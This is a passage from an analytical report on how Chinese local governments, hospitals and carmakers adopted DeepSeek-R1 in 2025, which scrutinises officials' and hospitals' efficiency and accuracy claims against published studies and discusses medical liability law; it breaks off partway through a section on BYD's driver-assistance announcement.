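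News reports disagree on what some of the figures describe. Futian said that it had cut the time for "personalised" generation from five days to minutes. In Wang (2025), *AI 'employees' help streamline city services*, a district spokeswoman applied this to writing a government circular. Sixth Tone applied it to customised documents, and Xinhua to tailored administrative services. The original wording could also mean the time needed to set up a customised AI tool, which would make it a claim about software development.

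Repetition then made the figures look better established than they were. Xinhua reported Futian's figures on 18 March, and Shenzhen Daily's *DeepSeek-powered services accelerate smart governance* (2025) repeated them on 2 April. The Hong Kong legislators received some of them in May, with the caution that they were as reported. None of these accounts describes an independent test. Haizhu also promised an error rate "within 5 percent", the same figure Futian had given for its own documents.

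A few claims were highly implausible. The head of a data bureau in the Yangtze delta told a press conference that the system could process as much data in one day as the city's civil servants could in ten years, according to Kankanews, a Shanghai news site. The remark caused an argument online. It compares a computer's capacity with people's work, but most of what civil servants do is not data processing.

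Linyi, a city in Shandong province, added DeepSeek to its digital government system, which includes a service that builds credit profiles of businesses. According to Xinhua, the service had profiled more than 14,000 businesses and helped with the approval of loans worth 3.66 billion yuan, or about $510 million. These totals date from the service's launch, for which Xinhua gives no date, so it is impossible to tell how many of the loans came after the city added DeepSeek, or whether the model changed any lending decision.

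### Why officials moved together

Some of the rush can be explained without politics. Every city gained access to the same free model on the same day, DeepSeek was the most famous company in China at the time, and cities that already had government clouds could try R1 cheaply. But a cheap and useful tool would normally spread through quiet trials, so the many public announcements suggest that officials also wanted their superiors to notice.

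National leaders gave local governments good reason to expect support for adopting AI. On 17 February 2025, Xi Jinping met leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, including DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. In March, the annual government work report promised to continue the "AI Plus" initiative, a campaign to spread AI through the economy, and to support the wide use of large models. An article in a Peking University newsletter (2025) traces the phrase "AI Plus" to the 2024 work report, but China Brief notes that the 2025 report was the first to mention large models.

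Carnegie Endowment researchers describe AI Plus as more of a "policy meme" than a plan. It signaled to officials throughout the system what the leadership wanted and made it easier for them to find money and staff for AI projects, but it assigned no tasks to particular ministries. A city could present any DeepSeek installation as a contribution to national policy.

Longgang and Shenzhen installed DeepSeek before the meeting and the March report, so neither event can explain the first installations. Both could have encouraged the much larger group of local governments that followed. By late February, a cautious official would have found waiting harder to justify than installing the model.

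Instructions from city leaders had a more direct effect. In Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, for example, officials attended a session on DeepSeek on 15 February, where the city's Communist Party chief, An Wei, told them to master such models and use them in decision-making. The party's local research office also gave its staff a training manual, according to The Star's *Local officials in China told to use DeepSeek AI* (2025), a report from the South China Morning Post. Six days after the session, the city's high-tech zone had installed the full R1, connected it to a private collection of documents and begun using "digital civil servants", according to the local newspaper 郑州晚报 (2025).

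On 10 March Zhengzhou's market regulator launched a DeepSeek tool that suggests names for new companies and checks them against the naming rules. *郑州登记注册场景接入DeepSeek* (李, 2025) presents the tool as a response to the city leadership's call to bring in DeepSeek. The instruction to use the model came first, and the department then found a use for it. The tool may still be helpful, because people starting a company often propose names that are already taken or that break the rules, and a bad suggestion does them little harm.

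Leaders elsewhere gave similar instructions. Officials in Laibin, in the southern region of Guangxi, were told on 18 February to use AI to help with decisions and analysis. In Dalian, on the north-east coast, a training session on 14 February drew more than 1,300 people, including officials and representatives of over 500 companies. The South China Morning Post described the February instructions as the first time Chinese officials had been urged to use a specific model when making decisions.

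Cities and districts also competed to be first, often in narrow categories. Longgang was the first government body in Shenzhen to install R1, and Shenzhen was the first city in Guangdong to deploy it citywide. Zhengzhou's high-tech zone was the first district in the city to adopt it, and Zhengzhou was the first city in Henan to use DeepSeek for business registration. Carnegie Endowment researchers attribute part of the surge to provincial authorities that wanted to attract investment and show their competence. They compare it with the years after China's 2017 national AI plan, when local governments and state-owned companies also rushed to buy and promote AI.

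No published study seems to examine which cities adopted DeepSeek first, or why. *Bringing in horizontal strategic interactions* (Fan, Jing and Chen, 2025), the closest research, covers an earlier reform that let citizens take part in government online. It links local governments' tendency to follow one another to the wish to avoid blame. That motive would fit the later adopters of DeepSeek, since a city gains little recognition for installing a model after many others have, but its leaders may not want to explain why they haven't.

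The known cases suggest that earlier experience with AI helped local governments adopt DeepSeek quickly. Longgang and Futian both had working AI systems, and Wuxi, in Jiangsu province, had built a document-drafting tool on other models before it turned to DeepSeek. Wealth alone does not seem to explain early adoption, since the less wealthy cities of Hohhot and Zhengzhou also adopted DeepSeek in February. But these cases all come from cities that publicised their work, in Chinese newspapers that were looking for success stories. A proper study would need to include cities that waited, and to separate the date of each announcement from the date when staff could use the model.

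### Doubts at the time

From the start, Chinese newspapers reported doubts as well as successes. 舟山晚报 (2025), a newspaper in Zhejiang province, quoted a grassroots government worker who asked whether a program that hallucinates could understand what ordinary people want, and who would be liable when it went wrong. Lin, a new recruit who had just passed the civil service examination, wondered whether the job would last. Officials in Futian answered that the systems were assistants that would free staff from repetitive work.

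Residents complained, more practically, that automated services often made their lives harder. 上观新闻's *DeepSeek接入政务系统,公务员要下岗了?* (2025), a commentary from a Shanghai news site, cites a delegate to the city's legislature who said people flooded the 12345 hotline with calls because real people still answered it. It also describes someone who needed to prove a marriage at a government counter. The household register and a digital certificate in the official app both showed the marriage, but the clerk insisted on the original paper certificate because the office's machines would accept nothing else. A language model would not have solved that problem, which came from the office's rules and other software.

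Zhan Jianfeng, a professor at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, thought AI was good at repetitive tasks with clear rules but lacked the judgement for vague policies, emotional conversations and moral dilemmas. He warned that it could invent content and could not take responsibility, so people had to review its work. He also feared models would fall behind when policies changed, because updating them requires retraining and new checks. Retrieval partly solves this last problem, provided someone notices when a document is out of date.

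*DeepSeek在政务服务应用中的问题与对策*, by 李, 阮 and 吴 of the technology company People's Zhongke's research institute, contains the most detailed criticism. They put the number of government bodies using DeepSeek at over 100 and complained that some had installed it merely because others had. They also wrote that some places had bought computing equipment without working out what they needed, and got too little use from it. China Brief attributes similar concerns to researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, probably referring to this article. Ma puts the cost of an installation in the millions of yuan, a serious sum for a poor district.

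李 and colleagues also described an automated approval system that greatly shortened some steps but raised the total cost, because the office had to create new posts for people to check the results. This example is awkward for governments that promised both large savings and careful human review, because checking every draft properly takes up much of the time saved. The article ends by advertising the company's customer service system, which gave 李 and colleagues a commercial reason to criticise simple installations, but the argument about checking still holds.

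Documented errors are much harder to find than doubts. China Brief knew of no widespread reports of outages or failures in government services by late March 2025. The published accounts of these cities' systems also describe no case in which DeepSeek misled a resident or caused a mistake in an official decision. This is only weak evidence that such cases were rare. The agencies that hold the records were publicising their success. An official who corrects a bad draft has no reason to announce it, and a resident who receives wrong advice may never find out.

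The governments' own figures imply a fair number of mistakes. If Futian sends 95% of requests to the right department, one in 20 goes astray. Shen Xiao i, the assistant for Shenzhen's residents, scored close to 90% for accuracy in testing, according to 立法會秘書處. If the test questions resembled real ones, about one answer in ten is wrong or incomplete. Futian's guardians can catch an error before a document takes effect, but a resident who asks a chatbot about a benefit or a deadline presumably reads the answer before any official has seen it.

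## Adoption by hospitals

Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek about as quickly as local governments did, and often for riskier work. By 10 March 2025, seven weeks after DeepSeek released R1, 33 of the country's 100 top-ranked hospitals had announced an installation. Leading hospitals mentioned diagnosis more often than any other use. Most of their announcements did not mention testing beforehand, although some hospitals may have done it without saying so.

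### What the top-ranked hospitals announced

The most thorough study is *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), by Jiang, Wang and colleagues. In May 2025 and again in late June, they searched the websites of the top 100 hospitals in a 2023 national ranking and the hospitals' official accounts on WeChat, the messaging app where most Chinese institutions publish their news. They excluded hospitals that only planned to use DeepSeek and found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

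The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou, was the first to deploy DeepSeek, on 10 February. Over the following month the total rose to 37 deployments in 33 hospitals. (The paper's abstract gives 37 hospitals, but the body shows that some had more than one deployment.) The counts come from the hospitals' own announcements that a system was running, and the researchers warn that deployment does not mean full use.

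Hospitals intended 35 of the 58 announced DeepSeek deployments (60%) to help with diagnosis and 23 (40%) to recommend treatment or medication. This suggested more clinical use than the researchers had expected, as they had thought hospitals might be using DeepSeek mainly for superficial tasks such as drafting notes. Hospitals also listed clinical records for 29 deployments (50%) and appointments for 28 (48%), and many deployments had several uses. Mistakes in diagnosis are riskier than mistakes in booking appointments because they can seriously harm patients if doctors don't catch them.

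The announcements gave few details about the systems. Hospitals did not name the version for 32 of the 58 deployments, and did not name a particular specialty for 41. Only 21 announcements (36%) clearly mentioned a test before deployment, 13 (22%) gave a result, and five (9%) named a risk and said what the hospital was doing about it. None described the test cases, who judged the answers or how the hospital calculated its score.

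Jiang and colleagues infer that most hospitals installed DeepSeek without a thorough assessment, because they had so little time. This is very plausible for the hospitals that installed it in February, but less certain for later ones. The researchers accept that some hospitals may have kept their test results confidential.

### Hospital claims and published studies

The same team compared the hospitals' accuracy figures with those in 27 studies of DeepSeek on medical cases.

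| Task | Accuracy reported by hospitals | Accuracy in published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 90–100% | 62.0–88.9% against a known answer; 75.5–92.5% when clinical experts judged |
| Treatment and medication | 85–95% | 63.9–87.0% |
| Patient services and education | 86–98% | 47.5–100% |
| Clinical records | 90–97.5% | No figures |

The paper's discussion gives slightly different ranges for the studies, but both sets start well below the hospitals' figures. Some of the gap between the studies and the hospitals probably comes from the choice of task. For example, the 100% figure was for recognising tissue samples with no sign of disease, which may be much easier than diagnosing a newly arrived patient.

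The studies are also a weak basis for judging the hospitals' figures. Half of them used 21 cases or fewer, and 22 of the 27 used simulated cases. None tested a system that a hospital had installed, and R1 connected to good clinical documents might well have done better than the model alone. The comparison therefore shows that the hospitals published higher numbers with much less evidence, but not how far they exaggerated.

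Thirteen of the 27 studies warned of inappropriate recommendations, compared with one of the 58 hospital announcements. Fudan University's children's hospital said it had a framework for monitoring DeepSeek's clinical advice, but gave no details. Only one of the 48 hospitals reported a rule that the doctor remains ultimately accountable, though the other hospitals may have thought this too obvious to mention.

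Most studies of DeepSeek's performance in health care came too late to help the hospitals that adopted it early. The first appeared on 28 February, 18 days after the first hospital announcement. Only two of the 27 studies came out before April, and 20 came out after May. A hospital that installed the model in February had almost no published medical evidence about it, so it had to test the model itself or use it without testing.

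### How many hospitals adopted it

National counts of hospitals using DeepSeek in the first half of 2025 range from about 90 to more than 830, partly because they cover different institutions. The lowest comes from *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a medical journal letter by Chen and Miao (tertiary is the top grade in China's three-grade hospital system). The others appeared in *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’*, a South China Morning Post report published in The Star; in The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business; and in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI* (2025), an article by Wang and Zhou, two legal scholars from Hunan.

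| Date in 2025 | Count | What it covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | About 90 | Tertiary hospitals | *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* |
| Early March | At least 300 | Hospitals using it for diagnosis or decision support, grade not given | The Star |
| May | Over 755 | Hospitals and clinics | The Wire China |
| June | Over 830 | Hospitals of all grades, including 445 tertiary | Wang and Zhou |

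The February figure in the table covers only tertiary hospitals, the top grade, so some of the more than threefold rise over the next two weeks or so may come from adding smaller hospitals. The fairest comparison is between the February and June figures for tertiary hospitals, which show about a fivefold rise. A separate media tally of close to 100 hospitals in February included those that said they would use AI models from any developer. It was quoted in a news report on the AI Incident Database, a website that collects reports of problems with AI.

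Wang and Zhou write that the 445 tertiary hospitals in the June count were more than half of all tertiary hospitals, but they must mean more than half of the hospitals that had installed DeepSeek. China has nearly 40,000 hospitals, about a tenth of them tertiary, so 445 would be roughly one tertiary hospital in nine, and the total of 830 would be about 2% of all hospitals. The scholars' chart of provinces, dated 3 May, already adds up to 827, so either very few hospitals joined between May and June or one of the dates is wrong. The June count also relies on hospitals' own news.

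Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2025) report a nationwide survey in *Large-scale Local Deployment of DeepSeek-R1 in Pilot Hospitals in China*, which they posted on 16 May, less than four months after the model's release. Pilot hospitals are probably keener on the technology than most, so their answers would be a poor guide to the average hospital.

Hospital publicity also appeared in the medical literature. Chen and Miao's letter credits DeepSeek with a 40-fold gain in patient follow-up efficiency. The Wire China reports that a hospital in Xuzhou, Jiangsu province, claimed its robots could phone patients about their condition in 10 minutes, a job that had taken staff seven hours. That is a 42-fold gain, so the two may well be the same claim. The figure measures only the speed of the calls and doesn't show whether anyone notices when a patient is getting worse.

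### Which version, and at what cost

*Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which of the seven versions hospitals chose. It draws on WeChat announcements made by 20 March 2025 from the 20 top-ranked hospitals and ten others, mostly regional. Of the six top-20 hospitals that gave the size of their model, five had the full R1 and one, in Wuhan, had the distilled model with 32 billion parameters. Huashan Hospital in Shanghai ran both the full model and the 70-billion-parameter version to see which was better value.

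Eight of the other ten hospitals chose distilled models. Four used the 32-billion-parameter version, three used the 70-billion-parameter version and one used both. The remaining two had the full model. These totals match the paper's list of hospitals but differ from those in its text. Every hospital that described its method had chosen local deployment. The researchers attributed this partly to data rules and partly to the difficulty of removing personal details from patients' records.

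By one estimate, the 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek costs 100,000 to 300,000 yuan a year, the 70-billion version 400,000 to 1 million, and the full model at least 2 million (about $280,000). These estimates appear to assume too little hardware. The full model is listed with 160 GB of chip memory, but it needs about 336 GB even at four bits per parameter. The hardware listed for the two smaller models would be enough only for heavily compressed copies. A hospital that relied on these figures would therefore get a weaker model or pay more than it expected.

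Lv and colleagues argue that distilled models are good enough for routine work such as checking medical records, and that smaller hospitals mostly need help with paperwork. This is reasonable, but they did not test the models on such work. However, Rongxian Second People's Hospital, the lowest-graded of the ten hospitals they list, said it wanted its 70-billion-parameter model to support decisions and improve treatment plans. It probably has fewer specialists to check the model's advice than any other hospital on the list.

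The paper suggests that lower-level hospitals may be wiser to wait for more mature medical AI products. Two of its authors work for Digital Health China Technologies, a company that develops such products with hospitals. The advice may still be right, because small hospitals are poorly equipped to test a general model without help.

### The warning in JAMA

In a commentary published in the American medical journal JAMA in late April 2025, Zeng and colleagues asked whether hospitals were adopting DeepSeek "too fast, too soon". Zeng's co-authors included Wong Tien Yin, an eye specialist and the founding head of Tsinghua Medicine in Beijing. The Star described the commentary as a rare voice of caution in China, where DeepSeek had become a source of national pride.

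Zeng and colleagues worried first that hallucinations could lead to the wrong treatment. Doctors might come to rely on the model and stop questioning it. More careful doctors would have to verify its output when they had little time. As in government offices, thorough checking would use up much of the time the model saved.

The commentary also questioned whether local deployment protects patients' privacy, because each hospital becomes responsible for its own security and many lack the systems for it. The unprotected model servers that Qianxin found suggest the worry was realistic, although Qianxin did not count hospitals separately.

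Some evidence on over-reliance and extra checking comes from an older kind of medical AI. Wu You of Tsinghua University's medical school and her colleagues spent several years following doctors at two Beijing hospitals who used software to help read lung scans. According to China Daily's *Digitized medical services scale up, but real-world performance remains uneven* (2026), junior doctors relied on the software more, and for a while some of them raised more false alarms and took longer over their reports. Senior doctors were steadier and slowly improved. Wu sees the early decline as part of learning to work with the software. R1 works with text, so the results may not apply exactly to it, but they suggest that a hospital should expect doctors' performance to decline before it improves.

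Zeng and colleagues blamed hospitals' rush to adopt DeepSeek on pressure from "social media discourse", according to the Taipei Times (2025), and Jiang and colleagues add that hospitals feared looking backward. The government had not ordered them to adopt it. Wang and Zhou found no such order from the National Health Commission, although one online article claimed that it had told every tertiary hospital to adopt AI by 2025. In November 2024 the commission and two other agencies had issued a reference guide with 84 possible uses of AI, which encouraged adoption but did not require it.

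On 29 March 2025, expert groups from two professional societies published a consensus on how to install DeepSeek safely. It asked hospitals to assess their clinical needs, their data and equipment, and the legal and ethical risks first. By then, at least a third of the top 100 hospitals had already installed DeepSeek.

### The case for using it anyway

Supporters reply that doctors still make the decisions. Bruce Liu, a partner at the consultancy Simon-Kucher, told The Wire China that the consensus was to use AI for efficiency or a second opinion, and that it would not drive prescriptions. In February, Hunan's medical insurance bureau repeated a ban on AI-generated prescriptions. On this view, a model that hallucinates can still be useful as long as a doctor reviews its suggestions.

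They also cite the poor state of rural care. A 2020 study in The Lancet found that as few as a fifth of village clinicians could correctly diagnose unstable angina, a dangerous heart condition, and that fewer than half of those could prescribe the right treatment. Patients who can travel therefore crowd into the cities. In 2024, tertiary hospitals received 27% of all visits to health providers and half of all admissions.

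The Wire China reported on an 11-year-old girl from a village in Jiangxi province who spent days on a drip at a local clinic for what her mother thought was flu. She went to two more hospitals before reaching the provincial capital, and she turned out to have an aggressive lymphoma. A capable AI model at the first clinic might have flagged a serious illness sooner, though nobody can know.

Wong largely agrees with this argument. He regards AI as essential for China's health system and fears that a tragic accident would destroy trust in AI and delay its use by years, perhaps a decade. His group trained an AI system on 21 datasets from seven countries to help primary-care doctors screen for diabetic eye disease, then tested it. Doctors using the system detected the disease more accurately and in less time, and patients who followed its advice managed their diabetes better. Building and testing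 a tool like this takes far longer than the three weeks between R1's release and its first hospital installation.

The two replies do not fit together very well. A doctor must recognise a bad suggestion to overrule it, and the rural argument rests on the fact that many village clinicians could not. Wu gives this inability as one reason primary care has adopted little AI directly. The large hospitals that rushed to install DeepSeek had the doctors best able to check its suggestions and the least need for its help.

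### Chatbots and local doctors on the same cases

Si, Meng and colleagues, in *Quality safety and disparity of an AI chatbot in managing chronic diseases* (2025), tested how much a chatbot might help where doctors are weak. They trained healthy people to act as patients with unstable angina or asthma, answering questions from a fixed script. Between December 2023 and April 2024, these actors held 384 consultations with Ernie Bot, a chatbot from the Chinese internet company Baidu. In February 2025, the researchers used the same cases in 40 consultations with DeepSeek-R1 and 40 with primary-care doctors in Luohe, a small city in Henan.

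| | Ernie Bot | Luohe doctors | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 77.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| Correct medicine prescribed | 94.3% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Unnecessary tests ordered | 91.9% | 35.0% | 100% |
| Unsuitable medicines prescribed | 57.8% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Average number of medicines | 4.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 |

Ernie Bot made the correct diagnosis far more often than the doctors, and R1 did so more often still. But both models ordered unnecessary tests in nearly every consultation and prescribed an inappropriate, possibly harmful medicine in more than half. The number of medicines prescribed, shown in the last row, may be one reason for the inappropriate prescriptions. A list of four to six medicines is likely to include both a right one and a wrong one, which would also explain why Ernie Bot prescribed a correct medicine more often than it made the correct diagnosis. The doctors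 often prescribed nothing, so they missed the right treatment but also did less harm.

The results may not apply more widely, because the study covered only two common diseases and doctors in one city, and scripted patients are easier to question than confused or frightened ones. R1 made no wrong diagnoses in 40 consultations, but its true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%. Ernie Bot prescribed an average of 4.5 medicines to patients who said they were well off and 3.7 to those who said they were poor.

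Over-testing could be hard to correct. According to The Wire China, health providers encourage doctors to order more tests and medicines than patients need, because these bring in income. A doctor in such a hospital has much less reason to reject a needless scan that the model suggests than to reject a dangerous drug. Health authorities are adopting their own AI tools to restrain this spending.

### Who is liable for wrong advice

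Wang and Zhou explain how China's Civil Code would probably apply if a doctor followed a wrong suggestion from the hospital's copy of DeepSeek and a patient was hurt. The patient would have to show an injury, a fault by the hospital or its staff, and a causal link between the two. If the claim succeeded, the hospital would pay, but it could recover the money from a doctor who acted with intent or gross negligence, for example by accepting a suggestion that plainly contradicted medical knowledge.

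The hard part is deciding what counts as fault. Wang and Zhou argue for judging doctors by a "reasonable doctor" standard, meaning what a competent doctor would have done in the same circumstances. Courts also consider how urgent the case was, the patient's individual condition and the local level of medical care. Chinese rules treat AI as an aid and require a qualified doctor to make the final diagnosis, so a doctor can't escape blame by citing the AI's advice. The hospital may also be at fault if it failed to evaluate the system, train its staff or keep the software up to date.

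The patient would find it harder to claim against DeepSeek. Chinese law makes producers strictly liable for defective medical products, so the patient need not prove the producer was careless. But this applies only if the software counts as a medical product. That depends on whether it processes medical data for a medical purpose and, in Wang and Zhou's view, on whether doctors rely mainly on its output. DeepSeek supplies a general model and tells users that its medical answers are for reference only. A company that built R1 into a diagnostic product would be more exposed to liability and would need to register the product as a medical device.

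A doctor can also get into trouble by ignoring the model. Wang and Zhou think a doctor who rejects a better new treatment and keeps using an old one for safety's sake might be at fault. But they would also protect any choice that a considerable number of respected colleagues would support, even if it later proved wrong. Cautious doctors will probably see this as a reason to keep doing what their colleagues do.

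No Chinese court seems to have dealt with a liability dispute over medical AI software by late 2025. Wang and Zhou searched the public database of judgments and found none. They also came across invented cases, including a widely shared story about a hearing in Beijing on 13 March 2025 at which a family demanded 3 million yuan over an AI misdiagnosis. They use it as a worked example in which doctors spent under two minutes on average reviewing AI reports, and conclude that so brief a check might breach a doctor's duty. The lack of real cases is only mildly reassuring, because lawsuits take time and a patient may never learn that a model was involved.

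Hospitals may also have to tell patients about the model. Doctors must explain a patient's condition and treatment, and need written consent for risky procedures. In an earlier case, a court held a hospital liable partly because it had not told a patient's guardian that it would use a surgical robot to place electrodes in the patient's skull. A text suggestion that a doctor reviews is a much smaller intervention, so the case is only a loose precedent. Wang and Zhou still think doctors should disclose how they use AI in diagnosis.

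Patients had also begun to consult DeepSeek. Wang and Zhou mention a man who used its answers to accuse his wife's cancer doctor of ordering excessive tests. They think courts should not treat such answers as proof of a medical error. But patients are sometimes right. One doctor, quoted in the report on the AI Incident Database, was furious when a patient used DeepSeek to question a treatment, then looked it up and found that the medical guidance had changed.

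### Comparison with American hospitals

American hospitals started earlier, so the Chinese rush was less exceptional than it looked. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a survey of 2,174 hospitals. In 2024, before R1 existed, 31.5% were using generative AI within their electronic records, and another 24.7% planned to do so within a year. The remaining 43.7% had no plans, were unsure or expected to take about five years, according to *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* (Becker's Hospital Review).

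The roughly 830 Chinese hospitals that announced DeepSeek deployments were a much smaller share of the country's hospitals than the American survey found using AI in the United States. The American survey also counted only AI connected to a hospital's record system, while a Chinese hospital could announce a deployment when it had little more than a chat page. China was unusual in how suddenly its leading hospitals adopted a single new model. Within a month, 33 of the top 100 had announced that they were using it.

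American and Chinese hospitals also used AI differently. Much of the quick American growth was in software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that by June 2025 nearly two-thirds of hospitals using record software from Epic, a large American supplier, had adopted such tools. Chinese hospitals named diagnosis as their most common use. A model's wrong diagnosis is harder to catch than a mistake in the notes, which a doctor who has just seen the patient can usually spot.

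Everson and colleagues found that some American hospitals had also adopted generative AI without complete safeguards. Hospitals that did the most to evaluate their older predictive software, which estimates risks such as a patient's chance of developing sepsis, were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than to be using it already. This suggests that proper testing slows adoption, even in hospitals with plenty of experience. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that by October 2026 generative AI had overtaken predictive AI, which 71% of hospitals had used in 2024.

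### Hospitals in 2026

By 2026, AI in Chinese healthcare was growing fastest where data are standardised and people can check the results. Wu told China Daily in May that reading scans was the leading use, and that hospitals were also using AI to review prescriptions and audit records. Large tertiary hospitals still usually tried new systems first, and few primary-care clinics had adopted them directly. She also warned that official approval shows only that a system works under controlled conditions, so regulators need to keep evaluating it once doctors use it.

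*Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 571 medical staff at 102 institutions in every province-level region of mainland China. Of those surveyed, 43.3% said their institution had deployed DeepSeek, with a higher share in the wealthier east (47.6%) than in the west (23.1%). But 80.4% had never used it to help write clinical records, the second most common use in the leading hospitals' announcements.

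Some respondents had no access to DeepSeek at work, but about 247 worked somewhere that had deployed it. Only 112 people in the whole survey had used it for records, so at least 55% of the staff who seemingly had access did not use it for this purpose. They may have used it for other tasks, which these figures do not cover. The researchers recruited through professional networks and online platforms, so the sample probably leans towards people interested in AI, and use among ordinary staff could be lower still.

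Respondents viewed DeepSeek more favorably than these habits suggest. About three-quarters saw value in it for training junior doctors, though just over half had ethical concerns. Among those who used it for records, about half used it to write progress notes and about half to write medical histories. Doctors can check both against what the patient said.

Research on DeepSeek in medicine has grown quickly but is still mostly weak. R1 ranked first of nine models in a Stanford University evaluation of clinical AI cited by Wang and Zhou, which suggests it can be useful. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine* (2026) reviewed 353 studies published between January and November 2025 and rated two-thirds of them as low quality and only 24 as high quality. It found no randomised trial that tested whether patients did better when their doctors used DeepSeek. A government plan from November 2025 calls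 for AI diagnostic tools throughout primary care by 2030.

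## Adoption by carmakers and state-owned companies

Carmakers and state-owned companies began announcing DeepSeek installations in early February 2025, at about the same time as the first local governments and hospitals. Carmakers mostly used the model in their voice assistants, and it did not steer or brake the cars. State-owned energy companies mainly used it to search documents and draft text, although several planned to use it in power plants and oilfields later.

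### The carmakers' announcements

Geely, a large carmaker, was the first to announce that it was adopting DeepSeek, on 6 February, 17 days after R1's release. Both companies are based in Hangzhou. Voyah, an electric brand of the state-owned carmaker Dongfeng, and Zeekr, Geely's premium electric brand, followed the next day. The Chinese industry news site Laoyaoba (2025) listed nine brands that made announcements on 8 February alone, including Baojun and Great Wall. BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, followed on 10 February.

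Li Fusheng (2025) reported in *Carmakers signing up to use DeepSeek AI* that more than a dozen major carmakers had integrated DeepSeek by 17 February, and that at least 20 had done so or planned to. Three days later, the overseas edition of People's Daily (2025) counted more than 20 "carmakers and brands". Such a count can include the same group more than once, since Geely owns Zeekr and Dongfeng owns Voyah.

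The table shows what some of the companies connected and which cars were to receive it.

| Company | Announced in 2025 | What it connected | Cars and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geely | 6 February | Training of its own models | Not specified |
| Voyah | 7 February | Cabin software | Courage and Dream; Courage update from 14 February |
| Zeekr | 7 February | Eva voice assistant | "Soon" |
| Baojun | 8 February | Lingyu cabin system | Xiangjing first; Yunhai and Yueye Plus by later update |
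| Great Wall | 8 February | Connected-car system | Not specified |
| BYD | 10 February | Cabin software and training of driving models | Not specified |
| SAIC-GM | 11 February | Cabin software | New Cadillac and Buick models |
| SAIC Volkswagen | 17 February | Cabin software, alongside a Baidu model | Teramont Pro |
| Li Auto | 19 February | Assistant app | In the app |

Baojun had the clearest claim to a finished product. Xiao (2025) reported in *Chinese Automakers Integrate DeepSeek into Smart Cockpits* on 10 February that the company had already installed the new system in its Xiangjing cars. Voyah described the Courage and the Dream as the first production models with DeepSeek, according to Williams (2025) in *DeepSeek Is Already Making Its Way Into Chinese EVs*. Reports differ on what was due to happen on 14 February. TechNode reported that owners would start to receive DeepSeek in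 an over-the-air software update, while Li Fusheng described the date as the start of "distillation and training", which could leave drivers waiting longer.

Other announcements covered much less. On 8 February, Great Wall's technology chief, Wu Huixiao, wrote only that a DeepSeek demonstration had run on the company's cars, according to Laoyaoba. Two days later, Reuters' *Great Wall Motor among Chinese companies using homegrown DeepSeek* (2025) reported the company's confirmation that it had "integrated" the model into its connected-car system. FAW-Volkswagen, a Chinese-German joint venture, connected DeepSeek to a platform that produces marketing content rather than to its cars.

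Established carmakers were keener to adopt DeepSeek than the newer electric-car companies. The chairman of XPeng, a newer company with strong driver-assistance software, said DeepSeek had impressed him, but by 11 February XPeng had shown no sign of adopting it. The consultancy CAM attributes such reluctance to a wish to keep control of the software, and warns that carmakers could come to depend on an outside model and that their assistants could end up differing only in screen design (*多车企接入DeepSeek，以AI为核心的智能化竞争加剧*, 2025). Li Auto compromised by letting users of its app switch between DeepSeek and the company's own model (Monika, *Li Auto integrates DeepSeek R1 model into Li Xiang Tong Xue*, 2025).

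### What DeepSeek did in the cabin

In a modern car voice assistant, one program turns the driver's speech into text. A language model then interprets the request and either writes an answer or issues a command to the car, such as turning on the heating. A third program reads any answer aloud. R1 handles only text, so it could take over only the middle step.

CAM describes three ways of connecting the model. In the simplest, the car sends a question to DeepSeek and reads out the reply. In the second, the carmaker combines several models and uses each for the tasks it does best. SAIC Volkswagen paired DeepSeek with Baidu's ERNIE, according to S&P Global's *SAIC Volkswagen integrates DeepSeek AI model into smart cockpit*. IM Motors, another Chinese brand, used DeepSeek alongside models from ByteDance and Alibaba.

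Geely chose the third way, distillation. It planned to train two of its own models on R1's outputs, one that turns requests into commands and one that starts conversations with the driver. Monika's *Geely announces deep integration of in-house developed Xingrui, DeepSeek R1* reported that the resulting system would interpret vague requests and choose among about 2,000 functions in the car. If a passenger says it is stuffy, for example, it would decide whether to open a window or start the fan.

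Distillation suits a car better than running R1 directly, because a small model can run on the car's own chips and respond without a mobile signal. It also lets engineers remove bad examples generated by R1 before training the small model. They would have needed to check the format of the examples carefully, since commands require structured output, one of R1's weak points.

Most drivers would have noticed smaller changes. Laoyaoba found that most carmakers were using DeepSeek for chat, looking up information and drawing pictures, though another model must have done the drawing. People's Daily concluded from carmakers' statements that they were mainly using it for voice control and training. Xiao cites a report by Guoyuan Securities, a Chinese brokerage, which found that the self-driving industry had not yet proposed any specific technical use for DeepSeek.

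### BYD and God's Eye

BYD's announcement that it was connecting DeepSeek to its cars' software caused the most confusion because the company made it at the launch of its driver-assistance plans on 10 February. BYD also said there that it would offer God's Eye, its driver-assistance system, across its whole range, starting with 21 models. The cheapest was the Seagull, at 69,800 yuan (about $9,600).

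Some reports then treated the two announcements as one. *BYD expands 'God's Eye' intelligent driving into its entry level cars* (Lim, 2025) reported that BYD was integrating DeepSeek into its "intelligent driving software", and China Brief described God's Eye as a "DeepSeek-supported driver-assistance system". Either description could easily lead readers to conclude that a chatbot was helping to drive the car.

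The most detailed account of the launch, by the Chinese technology news site 机器之心 (2025), describes something different. Yang Dongsheng, who runs BYD's driver-assistance work, announced that Xuanji, the computing architecture of BYD's cars, would connect to R1. BYD gave DeepSeek three jobs:

- In the cabin, it would help the assistant understand vague requests and unstated needs.
- In BYD's data centres, it would help a larger model that handles images and text to generate training data, especially for rare situations on the road.
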